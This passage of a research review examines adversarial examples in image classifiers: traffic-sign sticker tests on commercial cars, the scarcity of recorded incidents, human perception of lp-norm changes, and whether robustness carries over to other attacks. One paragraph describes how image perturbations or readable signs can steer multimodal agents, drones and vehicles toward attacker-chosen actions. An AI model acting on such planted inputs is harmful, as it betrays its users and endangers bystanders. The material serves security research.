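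*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also extends the slogan beyond the evidence for it, applying it to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are practical there: outsiders don't have the model, and the software isn't designed to answer their queries. But its claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade such software relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the paper doesn't independently confirm it.

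### Stickers on traffic signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the road-sign scenario on cars that people can buy. The researchers borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands and tried three published attacks, all of which use printed stickers to make a car miss a sign.

The software in the cars is secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against two public sign detectors and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives and also checked that every car recognised the unaltered signs.

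Only two of the 30 combinations ever worked. Both succeeded every time against the same car's recognition of stop signs, but neither attack fooled that car's recognition of speed limits. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original papers tested how well their attacks carried over to other models. One attack that had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper failed on all four of these cars.

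Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is memory. In one experiment they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Such a car needs to recognise a sign only once on its approach, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one trying to make the car detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

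Suppose that the car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign, and that the attack succeeds at each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide a sign}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake a sign}) = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

These figures assume that a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection. A sticker that hides the sign 90 percent of the time then fools the car on only 35 percent of approaches, while a fake sign that the detector accepts 10 percent of the time fools it on 65 percent. Real video frames are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect of memory. When Wang and colleagues included memory in their own calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the reported figures of roughly 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

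Memory can't be the only explanation, though, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that the stickers fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter too. Evtimov and colleagues had also reported in 2020 that a model's output varies a great deal from frame to frame when a camera films a physical adversarial object, which makes attacks harder.

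Wang and colleagues ran the tests at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They had to rebuild the three attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. In laboratory tests, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better. Four cars are too few to estimate a precise success rate for the whole market. The two combinations that worked every time are still a real weakness, and the researchers reported them to the manufacturer.

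These stickers were plainly visible, so the attackers had much more freedom than a norm ball allows. Attacks designed on public models still rarely worked on the products. This doesn't show that a particular car is safe, since an attacker could buy one and keep trying stickers until an attack succeeds.

### Recorded incidents

Official taxonomies of attacks, such as NIST's 2025 report, help people describe incidents but don't count them, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

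Collections of cases come closer. In 2025 Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They classed three as evasion:

- Researchers found that the antivirus product Cylance trusted files containing certain strings of text, and that adding those strings to malicious files made them look harmless.
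- Researchers evaded a spam filter from the company Proofpoint by building a copy of its model and testing emails on the copy.
- Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government facial-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices.

None of the three attacks involved a small change to an existing picture. The tax fraud was the only one carried out by criminals, who impersonated other people. The Cylance attack was a rediscovery of the good-word trick that Lowd and Meek had described for spam in 2005.

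Two more of the eight cases involved computed perturbations: a printed patch worn on a hat to evade face recognition, and a sound played during speech to fool a voice-identification system. Both were academic demonstrations, and the patch was so conspicuous that it would probably draw attention to the wearer.

Three evasion cases are far too few to give a meaningful percentage, but the way Raff and colleagues chose their cases makes the result stronger evidence than such a small sample would usually be. They left out catalogue entries that relied only on human effort, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages, and added well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. Both choices should have made technically sophisticated attacks more common in the collection, yet it still contained no case of a criminal using a small, optimised image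 change.

### Where a subtle image would help

Some cases better support the lp threat model. In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged attacks by whether they involved new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Attacks on ad blocking met all three criteria. For malware, however, he wrote on one slide that lp changes "don't matter".

Full-knowledge attacks are plausible against antivirus programs, as they are against ad blockers, because an attacker can install a copy and study it. Raff and colleagues generally advise companies against adopting robust models, but they call robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in the Cylance case.

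Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, give attackers further opportunities. Some of these models operate computers for users, looking at screenshots and deciding what to click. Suppose a dishonest seller on a shopping site wants such an agent to choose a particular product. The seller controls the product photograph, which the agent will see, but so will moderators and other shoppers. If the photograph contained a visible instruction to the agent, moderators might notice it and remove the listing, though they would have no chance to correct the agent's decision. A change that people can't see might stay up for weeks.

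A norm ball describes this seller's situation badly, even though subtlety is useful to the seller. The moderators have never seen an original photograph, so the seller can use any picture that looks like an ordinary product photograph. In the 2018 classification, this is a non-suspicious input. The norm ball fits better when people know what the picture should look like, as with a company's logo or a famous news photograph. Even then, the limit is whatever change viewers would fail to notice, which need not be 8/255.

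An attacker doesn't need to be subtle if only the machine will see the image in time. The Decoder reports on experiments in which researchers misdirected AI-controlled vehicles and drones with signs that anyone could read. A drone looking for a police car accepted a civilian vehicle with a sign that read "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". The attack on the drone's tracking system succeeded 95.5 percent of the time. In another test, a sign saying "Turn left" made a model begin a dangerous turn, although it normally braked for pedestrians. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real robotic vehicle.

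Even when people look at the picture in time, an attacker needs a subtle image only if there is no easier way to influence the machine. An agent that reads a web page processes its text as well as its images, and malicious text is often simpler to use. Subtle images may become more attractive as developers block malicious text or users watch their agents more closely.

### What the missing reports can show

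At the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues return to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often an attack would become known.

Suppose that attackers have carried out $n$ attacks with small image changes, and that each has a probability $d$ of ending up in a public record. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no record at all is

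$$(1-d)^n .$$

If each attack has a 1 percent chance $d$ of being recorded, a hundred attacks would all go unrecorded about 37 percent of the time, but five hundred would less than 1 percent of the time. On that assumption, an empty record makes a large number of attacks unlikely but is only weak evidence against a few dozen.

Nobody knows $d$, but there are reasons to think it is low. A picture with an invisible change looks normal, so a company may treat the model's error as an ordinary mistake. Companies may also prefer not to disclose successful attacks. Grosse and colleagues tried to learn how easily practitioners would detect attacks, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. Crude attacks are easier to recognise, so they probably make up a larger share of recorded attacks than of all attacks.

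The absence of attackers may also be temporary. Raff and colleagues think nobody has seen white-box attacks in the wild probably because they are difficult to carry out. They expect attacks on the model to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their conventional security. Banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models have the most reason to prepare, because a successful attack on them would be worth a great deal of effort to an attacker.

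A company can get better evidence by looking for attacks itself. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of a model's answers. This works well for small image changes, because a person can still see what the picture shows and will notice the model's mistake. If a random sample of 3,000 inputs contains no attacks, the company can be 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1 percent of all inputs.

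Whether that is reassuring depends on the damage each attack does. Raff and colleagues put the break-even point between ordinary and robust models into a formula. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks that always fool an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ but never a robust one, and all errors cost the same, the robust model may give up accuracy $z$ as long as

$$z < A\,p ,$$

leaving aside the cost of training. A model with 95 percent accuracy that faces attacks on 1 percent of its inputs could therefore give up 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, roughly the same sacrifice is worthwhile when only one input in 10,000 is an attack. To rule out that rate with the same confidence, the company would have to check about 30,000 inputs and find no attack among them.

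## Whether small norms match what people see

Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a model's answers, which works only if people still see the same thing in a picture after an attack has altered it. Researchers assume the same whenever they give an altered picture the label of the original.

They have used norm balls to stand for changes that people would not notice, and also for changes that leave the label correct. These are different standards. A viewer can notice a scratch on a photograph of a dog and still see a dog. In either case, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that a distance $D$ with a budget $\epsilon$ has to satisfy two conditions:

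$$x' \text{ looks like } x \;\Rightarrow\; D(x,x') \le \epsilon, \qquad D(x,x') \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; x' \text{ looks like } x.$$

Sharif and colleagues concluded that a small lp norm is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two pictures to look alike. It isn't necessary if the lp ball leaves out harmless changes, and it isn't sufficient if the ball includes changes that matter.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

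The one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues mention is a simple, harmless change that a norm ball leaves out. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, and the boundary moves one pixel to the left. A column of 32 pixels turns from black to white, so 96 values across the three colour channels change by 255/255 each. That is about 32 times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. The l2 size of the change is $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$, almost 20 times the usual budget of 0.5.

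Slightly shifting or rotating a photograph can also produce a large change as measured by lp-norms. Sharif and colleagues measured two pictures that another team had shifted and rotated slightly, causing a network to mistake a dog for a cat in one and a horse for a truck in the other. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the l-infinity norm of the change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

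A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. If every pixel value in the original is between 0.13 and 0.87, an l-infinity ball with a radius of 0.87 contains every possible picture. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that among pictures at the same l2 distance from an original, some look obviously different from it and others take a long time to tell apart from it. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for differences.

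### What people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested all values of $p$ at once to see whether another would do better. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change to it step by step until they could just see the change. The analysis included the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

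If a change moves $s$ values by $a$ steps each, its lp size is $a s^{1/p}$. Two changes to the same number of values therefore have the same size at every step, whatever $p$ is. If any lp norm matches human sight, people should notice both at the same step. With the cat, however, the median participant noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at step 37, but a change to 288 scattered red values only at step 62.

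In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps, but noticed the same kind of change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to see. Across all their data, $p = 3$ fit best, though only loosely, and the standard benchmarks don't use it.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used lp norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

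Studies disagree on whether people notice changes within the standard budgets. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one was altered. Participants spotted more than 80 percent of the changes at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest, at 1/255. They had seen a heavily altered example first, so they knew what to look for.

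*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that at 4/255, volunteers could pick out the altered photograph of a face no better than chance. They succeeded 61 percent of the time at 8/255 and 88 percent at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who were looking for altered images spotted only 27 percent of them at 8/255 and 42 percent at 16/255.

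These studies used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A second test in the 2026 paper shows how much the attack method alone can affect how visible the changes are. Ten participants saw 40 images, each altered by one of four methods with the same budget of 16/255, and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84 percent of the images from one method and only about 30 percent of those from two others.

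Some researchers have therefore become more careful about their wording. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated images, doesn't call its changes imperceptible, even at 8/255. A robustness test can still be valid when the changes are visible, as long as the image still matches its label.

### Changes that alter the label

Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people what pictures showed, to test whether people still label altered pictures correctly. Some participants saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool a network, and others saw pictures altered to fool both a network and people. The networks came from Mądry and colleagues and were among the most robust of the time. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

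| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the most deceptive digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. Participants who saw these digits were nearly as confident in their answers as those who saw the originals.

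The CIFAR-10 budgets were much larger than today's standard ones: the l-infinity budget of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255, and the l2 budget of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accepted that smaller budgets might not fool people. They also stressed that they had shown only that an attack within their budgets can fool people, not that every such attack does.

Pictures like these are a particular problem for robust classifiers. If someone turns a "3" into a "5" without leaving the norm ball, a classifier that is robust throughout the ball must still answer "3". Jacobsen and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), called such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. Writing $h(x)$ for the label that people give, the version limited to a norm ball requires

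$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad h(x') \ne h(x), \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier changes its answer when it should not. Here it keeps its answer when it should change it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no budget prevents both errors. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters a picture's true label. With a budget above $\epsilon^*$, a fully robust classifier is wrong about some pictures in the ball. With a budget below it, the ball leaves out harmless changes larger than $\epsilon^*$, such as a small shift, and the classifier may still fail on those.

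Only a distance that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would avoid this problem. Anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by taking one labelled picture from each class and giving any new picture the label of the nearest one. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as classifying perfectly.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on handwritten digits, the only images for which researchers had networks that could withstand large changes. Their program took a digit, shifted and rotated digits of other classes to find the closest match, and altered the original to resemble it. They also made some examples by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an example counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them gave it the same new label.

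At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the program changed the label of 21 percent of the digits. At 0.4 it changed 37 percent, and the handmade versions changed 88 percent. An attack that altered about 26 pixels succeeded on 55 percent.

A certificate does not protect a classifier against changes that alter which digit people see. One defence came with a proof that it would classify at least 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that budget, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label, which was often no longer correct.

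Robust training made these errors more common. Among digits whose label the program had changed within a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's answers matched people's on a third, while those of a network trained with PGD at the same budget matched on none. The errors became more frequent as the training budget grew, and even networks trained at 0.1 made more of them than the undefended one.

A classifier can ignore small changes that alter a digit's correct label and still do well on the ordinary test set, because that set contains hardly any borderline digits. Apart from pairs involving 1s, the closest two images of different digits that Goodfellow found differed in 63 pixels, more than twice as many as Tramèr and colleagues needed to change a label. The classifier may be relying on crude clues. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit in this collection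 is an "8", although it has little to do with what makes a digit an "8".

Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not remove it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on examples of both at once. People had to label the altered digits for this training, because the program that made them sometimes labeled them wrong.

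Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 77/255 and 102/255, roughly 10 to 13 times the CIFAR-10 standard of 8/255. The experiments on digits show how a classifier can be wrong because it is robust, but they don't show whether this happens at 8/255.

### Invalid images at the standard budget

Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that it does. They had set out to learn why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained so far below clean accuracy, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted formulas known as scaling laws to the results. With perfect synthetic data, one of these takes the form

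$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights in the network and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, that limit is about 90 percent.

Matching human performance would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. But they extrapolated far beyond any network they trained and assumed that training methods would stay the same.

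Their best network classified 73.71 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack and misclassified the other 2,629. Three people labelled all of these attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 labelled them too. The people later labelled the original versions, and their average accuracy was 25 percent lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

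To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right. The three people, leaving out GPT-4, had averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the difficult ones, which gives

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\% .$$

This is close to the limit from the scaling-law study, which concluded that neither people nor networks can get much beyond 90 percent accuracy because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

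An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had created a clear picture of something else. The rest showed nothing that people could clearly recognise.

Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49 percent, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 percent. The gap stays at about 17 points. Removing the invalid images makes a score near 100 percent a more reasonable goal, but it doesn't show that the network is closer to human performance.

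The main weakness is the panel of three judges, who all belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study, and who were too few to show how much people vary. The estimate of human accuracy is also probably too high, since nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right. Some of those might also be invalid, in which case the network kept a label that no longer fitted and the benchmark counted an invariance error as a success.

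The agreement between the two estimates also does not prove that invalid images set the limit. The certified digit classifier kept the original label on 96 percent of altered digits, including many that people read differently. A network can therefore score higher than people on this kind of test by ignoring changes that people would see.

Bartoldson and colleagues published some of their images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence, but no independent group appears to have repeated the study with a larger panel. The closest support comes from *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which examined attacks at 8/255 on a defence that combines views of a picture at several resolutions. It observed that successful attacks "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, but did not measure how often.

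The problem may also grow as defences improve, because a more robust network ignores many of the patterns that fool an undefended network but mean nothing to people. An attack then has to change features that people also use. Gaziv and others, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that images made to attack a robust network fool people more easily. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of ImageNet classifiers, concludes that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do.

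Invalid images may affect training as well as testing. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in adversarial training can also produce them. Altered images keep their original labels, so the network would learn wrong answers for the invalid ones.

### Are the attacked images too easy to detect?

A different objection is that the standard attack leaves traces that software can find. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, built a simple detector that breaks each picture down into coarse and fine repeating patterns, using a Fourier transform, and learns which combinations suggest an attack. They tested it on an undefended network and multiplied two rates to find how often an attack would still work:

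$$\text{success despite detector} = \text{share that fool the network} \times \text{share that the detector misses}.$$

AutoAttack fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, but the best version of the detector that used only the images caught all of them. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, also fooled the network every time, but the same detector missed 53 and 43 percent of their images, respectively. These attacks search for the smallest change that works, whereas AutoAttack can use the whole budget. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the standard setting is unrealistically strong.

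If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, the published scores imply that the detector also raised false alarms on about 8 percent of the unaltered ones. A typical robust model loses a similar amount of clean accuracy. The result doesn't settle whether people can see changes of 8/255, because software may find patterns that people can't see.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors in 2017. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack that takes no account of the defence always produces the same kind of images, so the defender can collect examples and train a detector on them, but an attacker who moves second can change the images in response. Lorenz and colleagues trained their detector on images from the attacks it had to catch and did not test an attacker who adapted to it.

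AutoAttack also isn't designed to avoid detection. It tests whether the ball contains any picture that the classifier gets wrong, and an easily detected picture counts as much as any other. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine robust accuracy as a measure of the classifier alone, but it shows that the score can greatly overstate the danger to a system that has a detector and faces attackers who don't know about it.

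A robust classifier might make a detector more useful, because attackers would need larger changes to fool the classifier, and these could be harder to hide. Lorenz and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, since their network wasn't trained to be robust.

Their criticism has still influenced how some researchers test models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, cites it as one reason for relying mainly on the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead of AutoAttack. The other reason is that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without robust training to less than 10 percent accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. But Lorenz and colleagues' detector caught images from the two simpler attacks about as easily as AutoAttack's, so changing the attack does little to address their objection.

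## Whether norm-ball robustness carries over to other attacks

A norm ball can be a useful research problem even if it describes attackers and human vision badly, provided that defences built for it also work against other attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped for this when they proposed lp adversarial examples as a toy problem. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought it wasn't happening, because the best defences didn't seem to help under other threat models. Several groups have since tested whether these defences carry over.

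### Stating the hypothesis

Let $R_S(f)$ be the accuracy of a classifier $f$ when an attacker may replace each picture $x$ with any picture in a set $S(x)$. Suppose that $f_0$ is an ordinary classifier and that $f_B$ has the same design but has trained against attacks in a norm ball $B$. The share of the gain that carries over to $S$ is

$$T = \frac{R_S(f_B) - R_S(f_0)}{R_B(f_B) - R_B(f_0)} .$$

If $T$ is 1, the training adds as much accuracy against the new attacks as it does inside the ball. If $T$ is 0, it adds none, and if $T$ is negative, it makes the classifier easier to fool. If the toy problem has helped with security, $T$ should be clearly positive for attacks the defender did not train against. The norm-ball score could replace other tests only if $T$ were large, or at least predictable.

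The values of $T$ below are only rough guides because they depend on the budgets, and a small enough budget makes any new attack look harmless. Extra training data or a better network design can also raise $R_S$, so a fair comparison holds both fixed.

### A defence that relied on thresholds

The early tests used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by changing only background pixels more than two steps from any bright one, which left the digit intact. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This attacker knew nothing about the network's weights, design or training data, and needed a median of only six tries to cause an error.

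A larger budget would not have helped, because a ball big enough to contain the pictures with altered backgrounds would also have contained other digits. But these changes were obvious, and nobody had claimed that the defence would resist them. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) therefore tried small changes measured in other norms. The table gives the accuracy remaining after all their attacks in each norm.

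| Network | Clean | l-infinity 0.3 | l2 1.5 | l0 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Ordinary, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

For the network trained against l-infinity attacks, $T$ is about 0.3 in l2 and about −0.2 in l0. An attacker who could change twelve pixels fooled this network on every digit, and it was more fragile to this attack than the undefended network was.

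Schott and colleagues' own defence, analysis by synthesis, learns a separate model of how each digit looks, then picks the digit whose model best reproduces the picture. Without pixel rounding, it had the opposite weakness, with high accuracy in l2 and l0 but almost none in l-infinity. The l-infinity ranking also depended on the budget. At 0.35 instead of 0.3, the version with rounded pixels would have ranked well above the network trained for 0.3.

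The third row of the table suggests how the l-infinity defence worked. Rounding each pixel to black or white gave a network with no adversarial training 64 percent accuracy in the l-infinity ball. Mądry and colleagues found that their own network had learned something similar. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, and in effect produced three copies of the picture cut off at different brightness levels.

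Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe each of these filters as

$$z = \max\big(0, \; \alpha (x - \epsilon)\big), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, an l-infinity attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and the filter still outputs 0. An attacker with an l2 budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels to 0.5 each, since $\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$, and all nine exceed the filter's threshold.

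The threshold also made the network look more robust in l2 than it was, because the filter's output is flat below $\epsilon$ and gives PGD no gradient to follow. In Schott and colleagues' tests, the network kept 88 percent accuracy under the l2 version of PGD. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, reduced this to 37 percent.

The network's thresholds work well against l-infinity attacks on MNIST because nearly every pixel in that unusual dataset is either black or white. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that building the thresholds into a network by hand gave good l-infinity robustness from far fewer training images. Colour photographs contain every shade in between, so thresholding them would erase much of what they show.

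### Trade-offs between attacks

The drop from 19 to 0 percent in l0 raises the possibility that robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this must happen in a simple artificial task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label most of the time. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$.

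Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 3, so $\eta$ is 0.03. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and another adds up the weak ones. When the label is +1, this sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct more than 99.8 percent of the time.

An l-infinity attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by 600, which moves its mean from 300 to −300. An l1 attacker, whose changes can total at most 2, can shift that sum by only 2 but can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. The classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the l-infinity attacker but not the l1 attacker, while the reverse is true of the classifier that uses the weak features.

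No cleverer classifier avoids this problem. With budgets of $2\eta$ in l-infinity and 2 in l1, Tramèr and Boneh proved that

$$\frac{\text{error}_{\infty} + \text{error}_{1}}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} ,$$

which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They proved a slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes paired with small rotations and shifts. Real pictures are much more complicated, and they caution that their proof doesn't make the conflict inevitable in practice.

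They did find a milder conflict on CIFAR-10. A network trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 kept 71 percent accuracy against attacks within that budget. Their published averages imply that it kept about 19 percent under an l1 attack and 9 percent under rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. An ordinary network scored 0 and 5.9 percent on these two tests, so $T$ is about 0.26 for l1 and 0.04 for rotations and shifts. Transfer from rotations to the l-infinity ball was even worse, as a network trained on rotations had no accuracy left there.

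Robustness from training against l1 attacks carried over much better. That network kept about 66 percent in its own ball and 53 percent in the l-infinity ball, which gives a $T$ of about 0.8. How much robustness carries over therefore depends heavily on the attack used in training, and in this experiment l-infinity, the field's usual choice, did worse.

A defender can also train against several attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh generated one altered version of each picture per attack and trained on the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10 this gave 61.1 percent accuracy when the attacker could choose between l-infinity and l1 for each picture. Judging by the networks trained on one attack each, up to 66.2 percent would be possible if robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to the other. On MNIST, joint training against l-infinity, l1 and l2 reached only about 50 percent, partly because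 the network again learned thresholds that defeated the gradient attacks used in training. Each added attack also increases the computation needed for training.

A network that withstands each attack separately may still fail against a combination of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget to rotate and shift the image and the rest for l-infinity changes. Accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST.

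### Attacks the defender has not seen

A defender rarely knows in advance which attacks to expect. Gilmer and colleagues suggested keeping whole families of content-preserving changes out of training and then testing on them. The original version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes a test of this kind on 100 ImageNet classes. The test averages a classifier's scores on six attacks, including warping, fog and snow, each optimised against that classifier. The best score on each attack was above 80.

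L2 adversarial training raised the average score from 14.0, for an undefended network, to 50.7. Scores improved substantially on every attack except fog, including several that look nothing like an l2 change, which is some of the best evidence that norm-ball robustness carries over to other attacks. Training against l2 and l-infinity together took twice the computation but raised the average only to 50.9.

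The results for l-infinity training were less encouraging. Up to a training budget of 4/255, the l-infinity score and the average on unseen attacks rose together. From 8/255 upwards, the l-infinity score kept rising while the average on unseen attacks fell, so choosing among these models by l-infinity score alone would have favored those that did worse on unseen attacks on average.

In an expanded version from 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a larger test with eight attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each attack applies a visual effect $A$ whose settings, $\delta$, the attacker can adjust:

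$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The Snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, Elastic warps the picture, and Kaleidoscope covers it with coloured polygons. PGD searches for the most damaging settings. The lp bound applies to these settings, so the pixels themselves can change a great deal. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human participants that the content was still recognisable. Defenders are not allowed to train on any of the eight attacks.

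The table shows some of the results. The last column gives each network's accuracy on whichever of the eight attacks hurt it most.

| Network and training | Clean | l-infinity 4/255 | Average, unseen attacks | Worst unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, l2 budget of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
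| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, l-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

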